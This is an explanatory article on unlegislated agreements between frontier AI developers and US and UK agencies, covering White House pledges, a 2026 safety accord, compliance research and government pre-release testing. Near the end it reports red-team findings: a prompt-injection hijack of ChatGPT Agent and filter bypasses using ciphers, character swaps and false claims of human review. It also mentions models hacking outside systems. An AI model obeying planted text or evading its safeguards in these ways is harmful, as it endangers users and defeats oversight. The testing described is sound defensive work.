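# Agreements between frontier AI developers and executive agencies made without a vote of the legislature

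## What are these arrangements, and in what sense do they bypass a legislature?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2023 these companies have settled much of their relationship with governments through agreements that no legislature voted on. The other party has nearly always been an executive agency, meaning a ministry, department or intelligence service that answers to the head of government and not to the legislature. In the United States, the government parties are the White House, the Commerce Department, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and the National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence. In Britain, the government party is mostly the UK AI Security Institute,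 which tests frontier models.

The agreements come in three kinds. The simplest is the voluntary commitment, a promise that no law requires and that has no stated penalty for breaking it. In July 2023, for example, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems for security and share information about risks (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, 2023).

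Under a testing agreement, a developer lets government evaluators examine a model, often before its release (pre-deployment testing). Some of these agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record intentions and procedures and usually can't be enforced in court. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The early-access programme that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 also belongs in this category because it gives officials access to models before release.

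Other agreements are defence and intelligence contracts, in which the government is a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after a similar award to OpenAI.

### What is confidential

Critics often call these arrangements secret without distinguishing between several complaints. A government and a company can keep secret how they negotiated, what they signed, or what they learn afterwards. Openness about one is weak evidence of openness about the others.

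The text of the June 2026 order is public, but most of the bargaining behind it was not. The White House had a version ready in May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that officials invited the leaders of five companies to a signing ceremony, then canceled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, had called the president that morning, reportedly to pass on concerns from some in the industry. The leaked draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order has 30, and the public record does not establish whose argument produced that number.

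The fact that these agreements are negotiated in private is a fairly weak complaint on its own, since legislators also bargain in private, and in the United States always have. But legislators must then present a text and vote on it, which does not happen with these agreements.

Secrecy about the text is more unusual. In the June order Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for early access, setting out who may handle a model, under what security and nondisclosure terms, and which partners get it next. Officials finished on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark for measuring a model's cyber capability and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the lack of classification did not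 mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The plan was to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Confidentiality is easiest to justify for evaluation results. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and a detailed account of what such a model can do might help an attacker or a competitor. Those risks don't explain why the rules of the process should be secret. A columnist at Semafor compared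 the process to drug approval and car safety tests, whose methods governments do not keep secret, but suspected that the White House had little to hide yet because the AI testing methods were immature.

An agreement can also be published while its results stay private. In September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI), and Trump posted it on his social network. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. The outside auditors report to a committee of each company's board, and none of the layers, as described there, includes a report to the public.

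### Three meanings of "bypass"

*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan complaining that the United States has no federal law on how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems. Without such a law, officials who make agreements with developers are mostly not evading an existing rule about frontier models. Saying that they "bypass" the legislature could therefore mean any of three more specific things: that no statute authorises the arrangement, that no vote approves its terms, or that nobody tells the legislature about it.

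No legislature voted on any of the arrangements described here, but that does not set them apart, because executives sign thousands of contracts under general powers. Congress passes purchasing laws and appropriates money, then leaves officials to settle the terms. No one expects it to vote on a contract for jet fuel. Frontier AI may well matter more than jet fuel, which is a reason for Congress to pass a law about it, but that does not make the officials' conduct irregular.

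Missing statutory authority is harder to judge. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but no particular act as the basis for the access programme. American lawyers usually approach this question through Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case of 1952. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's expressed will, with a "zone of twilight" in between where Congress has been silent. Frontier AI testing seems to fall in that middle zone.

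The absence of a statute is a stronger criticism the closer a government request comes to a command. An official needs very little legal power to make a request. The order seems to reflect this, since under section 3(c) nothing in that part of it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But that disclaimer means less if a company cannot realistically refuse. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that later in June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, while publicly objecting to the process becoming a long-term default.

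Keeping the legislature uninformed counts against an arrangement in nearly every case, because members cannot amend, fund or forbid something whose terms they have never seen. This is the main point of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 organisations signed, from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They wrote that policymakers need full access to the framework while they work on their own law, but accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some portions. Congress's intelligence committees have overseen classified programmes since the 1970s, so officials could brief members on the sensitive parts without publishing them.

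Complaints about secrecy and complaints about legal authority will often apply to different arrangements. The public rarely sees the terms of defence contracts, but these contracts have the strongest basis in statute. Congress authorised the "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract for prototypes that is exempt from most procurement rules, and the Defense Department used one for its 2025 award to OpenAI. The White House pledges are public but have no basis in statute.

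### What a statute or a formal rule would add

People outside the negotiations can read a statute's text before it takes effect, and constituents can look up the vote on it. The European Parliament approved the European Union's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and any European voter can find out how a given member voted. The choice between 90 days and 30 has no comparable public text or recorded vote.

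Agencies can also make binding rules under a statute that Congress has already passed. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an American agency to publish a proposed regulation, take written comments from anyone, and explain its final decision. The act exempts contracts and military functions from this, which is part of why so many of these arrangements fall outside it. Three large companies gave feedback on the draft of the June 2026 framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers argued that showing a framework only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and invites regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator. An open comment period would at least have let those smaller developers put their case on the record.

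After comment comes review by a court. A judge can set aside an agency's rule as arbitrary or as beyond the powers that Congress granted. Under section 5(c) of the June order, by contrast, nobody acquires a right that a court would enforce against the government. This is standard wording in executive orders, and it means that a company left off the list of trusted partners cannot rely on the order itself to challenge the decision. (It might still find some other ground to sue on.)

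The last and most obvious thing a statute adds is penalties. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, observes that the June order contains no binding commitments. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). An administration can still press companies to act. Officials from Trump's AI task force later met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but no statute sets a penalty for missing it. A later president could also drop the whole scheme alone, whereas a statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

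Executive agencies have practical and legal reasons not to wait for legislation. Statutes are slow to amend, and NIST describes the CAISI agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. A compulsory approval system for new models would probably need a new act of Congress, because the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over matters of great economic and political weight. For now, an official who wants access to a model has to ask the developer for it.

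The critics do not all want the same remedy. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the modest May draft because they thought it was better than access through back channels on terms that officials set case by case. A published order with no force behind it would at least have been a stable procedure. In the longer run, they look to Congress for stability. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, wrote after the events of June that policy had become a series of deal-by-deal reactions with no clear standard or public explanation. A well-drafted agency rule, or even a published framework, could provide much of what Bailey asks for without a statute, which is the most formal option.

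### Legitimacy

Most of these complaints are ultimately about legitimacy, which gives a decision a rightful claim to acceptance by the people it affects. Fabienne Peter distinguishes two uses of the word in her *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010). In the descriptive use, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe it is. In the normative use, it is legitimate only if it meets some standard, regardless of what people believe. The difference matters here because a White House ceremony could raise public confidence in AI companies without doing anything to justify it. The discussion below concerns the normative use.

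Philosophers have proposed several sources for legitimacy in this sense. Peter's survey covers consent, good consequences, and justification or approval by the public. Political scientists developed a more practical scheme for the European Union, which critics also accuse of making decisions too far from voters. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf borrowed from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address to distinguish input legitimacy, or government by the people, from output legitimacy, or government for the people. Under the first, decisions have a claim on citizens because they express what citizens have chosen through elections and representatives. Under the second, that claim depends on whether the decisions solve the problems citizens share.

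Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added a third term, throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output. Schmidt judges this process by whether it is competent, accountable, transparent and open to the people with a stake in the outcome. Schmidt also argued that good output can partly make up for weak input, and the reverse, but that good procedure cannot rescue a policy that nobody chose and that does not work. Bad procedure, such as secrecy, favouritism or capture, can discredit even a policy that people chose and that works.

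The scheme gives a mixed result for a CAISI evaluation. There is some input, because the evaluators answer to a commerce secretary who answers to an elected president, but that chain is long and applies to every other executive act too. The output could be considerable if testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it before release, though outsiders have trouble checking this because most of the results stay confidential. Throughput is the weak point, and the coalition's letter is almost entirely about it. The signers, who had not read the framework, did not say it was a bad one.

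On the narrower matters of text, enforcement and results, the three kinds of arrangement compare roughly like this:

| Kind of arrangement | Text public? | Enforceable? | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges to the White House | Yes | No stated penalty | Whatever each company chooses to publish |
| Testing agreements | Seldom in full; agencies usually announce and summarise them | Mostly not; developers take part by choice | A few evaluations; most stay confidential |
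| Defence and intelligence contracts | Rarely; often just the award and its maximum value | Yes, between the parties | Seldom |

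## What did the companies promise the White House, and have they kept the promises?

AI companies have made two sets of safety promises to the White House, one to President Biden in 2023 and one to President Trump in September 2026. By the end of 2024, researchers had found public evidence that companies had done about half of the items in the 2023 set. However, companies may have done some of the others without disclosing it, and some of the items they were credited with were easy. The 2026 promises are too new to judge, since their earliest deadline is 31 December 2026.

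### The eight pledges of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a White House (2023) fact sheet, and the companies then asked for another meeting about cybersecurity. On 21 July Biden announced commitments from these four and from Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a start-up with its own chatbot. According to *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023), Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives to meet Biden privately, while Google and Meta sent their presidents of global affairs, whose job is largely to deal with governments.

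Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen.

The White House published the finished text but not the drafts, so outsiders can't tell which phrases the companies asked for. It named the twenty foreign governments it had consulted, including Australia and the United Kingdom. The list of those consulted does not include Congress, although the administration promised in the same fact sheet to keep pursuing bipartisan legislation.

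In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to do eight things:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of flaws, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests should cover weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying and social harms such as bias.
2. "Work toward" sharing information about risks with one another and with governments.
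3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and what uses suit them.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
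8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these pledges are much easier to break than others. The pledge on weights is fairly exact. A company must limit access to people whose jobs require it, keep the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats. Under the seventh pledge, companies "commit generally" to aims such as advancing privacy and protecting children, and it is hard to say what would count as failing. Most of the signatories were already selling what the eighth pledge describes.

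The more exact pledges also have gaps. A company has to watermark only the systems it introduces after developing a watermarking method, and the text sets no deadline for developing one. The companies promised to publish their tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they could do so responsibly. That exception is sensible, but each company decides how broadly to apply it. When the companies signed, O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out that the pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

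### Which models the pledges covered

In July 2023, the pledges that mention particular models applied to none of the models then on the market. They covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one had to surpass. The September fact sheet describes testing of the companies' "AI systems before their release", which gives no indication of how much this limit excluded.

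The July wording also leaves unclear what date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, the pledges cover every later model that is more powerful than GPT-4, and there are now very many of these. If it means the date of each new release, a company could release a powerful model slightly behind a rival's best, and the red-teaming pledge would not apply.

The White House changed the test of which models were covered for the September signatories, so that each company had to compare a new model with its own most advanced one. The change was probably necessary, because Stability AI or Salesforce could have signed the July version and never had a model covered if it never built anything better than GPT-4. The September test still leaves out a company's smaller models, even if the company gives them away for anyone to modify.

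### What the compliance research found

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the most thorough attempt to check whether the companies kept their promises. They broke the eight pledges into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and scored all sixteen companies yes or no on each. Two of the researchers separately made all 480 decisions and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

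A company earned a point only if its own public documents, dated 31 December 2024 or earlier, showed that it had met the criterion. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and outside tests. To earn the point for empowering a trust and safety team, for instance, a company had to publicly identify the team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each pledge vary even more:

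| Pledge | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every listed risk |
| Information sharing | 53% | All sixteen earned a point for joining a government-run consortium; two earned one for sharing with government |
| Security of weights | 23% | Lowest of the eight |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
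| Watermarking | 92% | Half of the companies made no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described what its models could do; five published safety evaluations |
| Research on social harms | 55% | Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams |
| Large social problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

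The average score for watermarking is high partly because companies with no audio or image models to watermark got full marks. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any pledge.

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in the summary's list and full marks in the detailed table. With sixteen companies, that changes the average by about six points. Either figure is the lowest average among the eight commitments.

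It is less clear that security was the companies' worst failure. A developer has good reason not to describe its defences in public, and some of the signatories build few models of their own. Wang and colleagues accept both points but reply that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so companies must be able to publish something without helping thieves. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with controlled access. That reply seems right, but it supports a complaint about disclosure better than one about security.

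The same problem affects nearly every score in the study. Only the sixth pledge, on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything. On the other seven, a company could have done everything it promised and still scored zero because it told nobody. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

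The public reporting score is therefore the most informative, because the companies pledged to publish these reports, and failing to do so breaks the promise or comes close to it. Only five of the sixteen companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that earned the point, though some of the others could answer that they had released no model powerful enough for the pledge to apply.

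An earlier check had broadly similar results. A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. However, Heikkilä also relied mainly on what the companies chose to tell her.

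The scores can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because nobody measured the same 30 indicators before July 2023. The original seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, though both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the pledges better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. If Wang and colleagues are right, the pledges partly recorded what the leading developers already did. Such pledges would still be useful, since a company may find it more awkward to stop doing something it has publicly promised to continue.

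### What happened when Biden left office

The scoring ends three weeks before Trump's second inauguration, when a Biden executive order was still in force alongside the pledges. Biden issued the order in October 2023, after the companies signed, and it required developers of the most powerful models to share details with the government before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

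Trump did not cancel the pledges and had no need to. Before he took office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that Trump would not honour them in full and that companies would face less federal pressure to act in the public interest. The companies, not Trump, had made the promises, but the point about pressure was a good one. No office in the Biden administration had been responsible for checking the pledges, so the new administration could let them fade without announcing anything.

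In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, noticed that the 2023 commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, replied that the removal was not a change in substance, that a fix was coming, and that "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments" (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025).

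Anthropic had been the best of the companies at this kind of record-keeping. Wang and colleagues single out its web page, which matched each of its commitments to the steps it had taken, as an example for others. In the version Anthropic updated in July 2026, labels link the entries on testing, security and reporting to a G7 code of conduct, promises made at a summit in Seoul and several other pledges, but not to the 2023 White House commitments. The page still lists the practices themselves (red-teaming, rewards for reported flaws, reports on each new model), so Clark may well have been right about the substance. But it has become harder for an outsider to hold the company to the 2023 text.

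It is unclear whether the pledges are still in force. The companies said they intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text does not specify whose regulations. California now has a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Anthropic has written a separate framework to comply with it. The European Union's AI Act also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. A company that wanted to drop the 2023 pledges could argue that these laws have replaced them. The argument would be weak for watermarking or research on bias, which SB 53 does not cover, and stronger for catastrophic risks. No one was assigned to interpret the text, so each company can decide for itself whether the pledges still apply.

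### The 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the companies signed on 29 September 2026, fits on one page. It followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Trump also signed a separate executive order that day. According to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, the order only makes the new name for AI official. It does not change what companies must do.

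The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. All of them except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the original seven signatories in 2023, did not sign. Their absence matters because both build their own models and sell other developers' models to businesses through their cloud services.

The accord has four layers, which define who should check a company's frontier models more than what they should check for. The company has internal controls, and an internal team reviews whether they work. An external auditor then examines the controls, and an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement. Banks and other listed companies organise risk control in much the same way.

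The companies "should implement" these layers, which is softer wording than the "commit to" used throughout the 2023 text. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, though a one-page political document may not follow that convention. A company that leaves out a layer faces no penalty. No government body reviews the controls or the audits, and companies have no duty to publish their auditors' findings.

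Placing the auditor under the board is probably the accord's best feature. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. Managers might ignore an internal review team in the same way, but an auditor who reports to independent directors can bypass them. The directors still have to be willing to overrule the managers. They also owe their duties mainly to the company, and people harmed by a model have no seat on the committee.

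The accord also mentions later "laws or regulations", so Congress or an agency could still write the four layers into binding rules. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House is considering this. The Biden White House was much firmer in 2023, when it called the pledges only a first step and wrote that managing the risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

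Those involved disagreed about how much they had done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job finished. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution.

His phrase "morally binding" should be taken seriously, because people have a moral duty to keep promises. But a promise is normally made to someone, who can release the promiser from it. If the companies made theirs to the president, he or a successor could release them without asking anyone, or stop bringing it up. If they made it to the public, no president can release them, but the accord gives the public no right to see the audits that would show whether they had kept it.

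### The task force and its deadlines

Within a week Trump had announced a task force on AI, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that its members would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Clayton's office coordinates the spy agencies and has no power to regulate companies. However, he knows about audits because from 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of listed companies.

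The accord contained no dates. In early December the task force and the six companies met and agreed on dates, which the White House then published on social media. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the five steps each company has now accepted. The last column below is an assessment of what someone outside the company could confirm.

| Deadline | Step | Could an outsider confirm it? |
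|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor names the firm |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, assuming that the announcement is public |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
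| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The steps remain voluntary, and the last is only an aim. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on 30 December and receive its report in 2028 without missing a deadline.

The task force's 120-day charter, counted from the group's announcement in early October, expires at about the end of January 2027, just as the second set of deadlines falls due. Unless Trump extends the charter, the group that agreed the dates may no longer exist to ask whether the companies met them.

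### Does it matter that companies choose their own auditors?

Critics of the accord object that each company picks its own external auditor. An auditor that depends on a client for its next contract has a reason to go easy on that client. One of these critics heads Schellman, which sells audit services. Stricter rules on who may audit an AI developer would probably bring work to firms like Schellman, though that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

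There is good evidence that the worry is real. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central pool, and spot-checked their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully than the others, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. Because the experiment made all these changes at once, the new pay arrangement and the spot checks may have mattered as much as taking away the factories' choice of auditor.

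Listed companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and few people conclude that financial audits are worthless. But those audits come with several safeguards. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, American law has required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, so that managers don't pick the people who check their work. A public board inspects the audit firms, outside bodies write the accounting rules, and shareholders can read the auditor's opinion. The accord has a counterpart to the board committee but not to the other safeguards.

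The absence of outside rules may be a bigger weakness than the choice of auditor. The companies have agreed to have minimum *internal* standards in place by 31 January. An honest and independent auditor could confirm that a company follows its own standards perfectly even if those standards are poor. A common standard would also let outsiders compare the six companies. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards need to exist, which is odd, though it may be so that the auditors can help to spot gaps in the drafts.

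Defenders of the accord can argue that its dates and named duties improve on the 2023 promises because people can check them, and they are partly right. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" is a much better promise than "protect children", and Wang and colleagues had urged this kind of precision. They also recommended that governments fit commitments to the companies making them. The accord does this better too, because all six signatories build large models, although Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker.

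Their remaining recommendation was public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing on what each company had done. The accord has no such provision. Of the five steps agreed in December, companies have to announce only the roadmap. For the other four, outsiders depend on what each company decides to disclose, as they did in 2023. Even if a reporter confirms that a company has hired an auditor, the public still may not know whether the auditor saw the most capable models, what it tested or what it found.

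Companies could close much of this gap without a new law or accord. Each could name its auditor, publish the standards it gave the auditor, and release a redacted summary of the findings. The accord forbids none of this, and a company with good results would have strong reasons to do it.

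## How do the agreements with the American and British testing institutes work?

Since 2024, leading developers have let government testers examine their models before release. These testers don't work for the developers, unlike the outside auditors planned under the 2026 accord, who will work for the companies they audit. A developer gives a government institute access to a model, and the institute's specialists try to make it do dangerous things and tell the developer what they found. The developer then decides how to respond, because neither the American institute nor the British one can stop a release. The two institutes differ mostly in what they publish. The British institute has published findings about named American models as recently as 2026, while the American institute has published very little about them since 2024.

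### The American agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after Biden's executive order of October 2023. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum established a framework for giving the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks. FedScoop pointed out that this went further than the White House pledges, under which no company had agreed to let officials examine a model.

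That same week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of very large models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's memorandum by writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level". TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* read this as indirect criticism of the bill, and added that companies would face penalties for breaking the state law but not a voluntary memorandum. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later.

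The Trump administration dropped Biden's executive order but renegotiated the memoranda. In June 2025 it renamed the institute CAISI, removing "safety" from the name, and it has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, a spokesperson said that the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). At least five developers therefore have agreements with the institute.

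It is unclear what the renegotiation changed. NIST attributes it to directives from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and to the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. In the 2024 announcement, officials wrote about safety in nearly every paragraph and promised work "across a range of risk areas". In the 2026 announcement, they wrote about national security and international competition, and did not use the word "safety". The change may be more in the vocabulary than in the work, because the institute's published tests under Biden already dealt mainly with biology, hacking and software engineering. It is also possible that the testers have stopped looking at some kinds of harm.

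No full text of any of these agreements appears to be public, so outsiders can't settle this by comparing the old and new versions. Neither the government nor the companies seem to have published one, and none seems to have been released under freedom-of-information law. (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a recent lawsuit over AI testing records, but that lawsuit concerns the separate White House framework.) Without the texts, outsiders don't know how long before release a developer must provide a model, whether it may hold some models back, what either side may publish, or how either side can leave the agreement.

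The government sometimes publishes agreements about AI testing. The Department of Energy (2024) posted its signed memorandum with the Commerce Department, which covers how their staffs will exchange information and how the national laboratories will take part. An agreement with a company probably contains more commercially sensitive information. That would be a reason to black out some clauses, but a poor reason to withhold the notice period.

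### A test, step by step

The test begins when the developer provides access. NIST's announcements give no minimum number of days. The timing matters because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before they release it. Testers who start early may examine a version that differs from the finished product, but starting late may leave them too little time. In their two joint reports, published in late 2024, the American and British institutes warned that they had worked for a limited period with finite resources.

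The developer also decides which versions of a model to hand over. CAISI needs some versions without their full safeguards so that its testers can find out what the model is capable of. If an ordinary commercial model refuses to help make a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusal worked but not whether the model could have helped. The testers also need versions with the safeguards switched on, to see how well they hold up against someone determined to get round them. A developer that supplied only the commercial version would leave the question of capability mostly unanswered.

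CAISI doesn't employ enough specialists to judge every answer itself, so it draws on other agencies through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, which it set up in November 2024. The first members included the Defense Department, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Staff at a nuclear weapons laboratory can recognise a dangerous answer about weapon design that a computer scientist would miss. Under this arrangement, a developer that signs an agreement with a civilian standards body may also have military and intelligence staff looking at its unreleased model.

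Some tests must be done in classified settings. If the correct answer to a question about nuclear weapons is secret, the testers can't write it down on an ordinary computer, and they may not be able to tell the developer exactly what the model got right. The May 2026 agreements allow such testing. However, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the institute's duty is to lead *unclassified* evaluations. The National Security Agency has the main role in the classified cyber tests that Trump ordered in June.

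After testing, the institutes report their findings to the developer. The best public account of this step comes from blog posts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published in September 2025 about flaws the American and British institutes had found. OpenAI's post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws in it. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other defences would block them. CAISI's staff then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which someone plants text that the agent reads and obeys as if it were an instruction. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites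 where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

The British institute instead tested whether people could get round the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it versions with the refusals removed and prototypes of the safeguards, and received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Anthropic's post described similar work on the filters that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers got harmful requests past them by writing in cipher, swapping characters, and falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. One of the weaknesses led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them.

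The companies published these findings themselves. CAISI followed about two weeks later with a short notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which referred readers to the companies' posts and gave no details of the flaws. The findings are good evidence that the testing can be useful, but weaker evidence of how well the arrangement usually works, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose which flaws to write about and had a strong incentive to choose ones they had fixed. If a company ignored a serious warning, outsiders might not hear about it.

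After testing, the developer alone decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead regardless. CAISI's duties include writing guidelines, making voluntary agreements, running evaluations and representing American interests abroad, but not approving or forbidding a release. In the May announcement, NIST also described the improvements that follow from testing as "voluntary".

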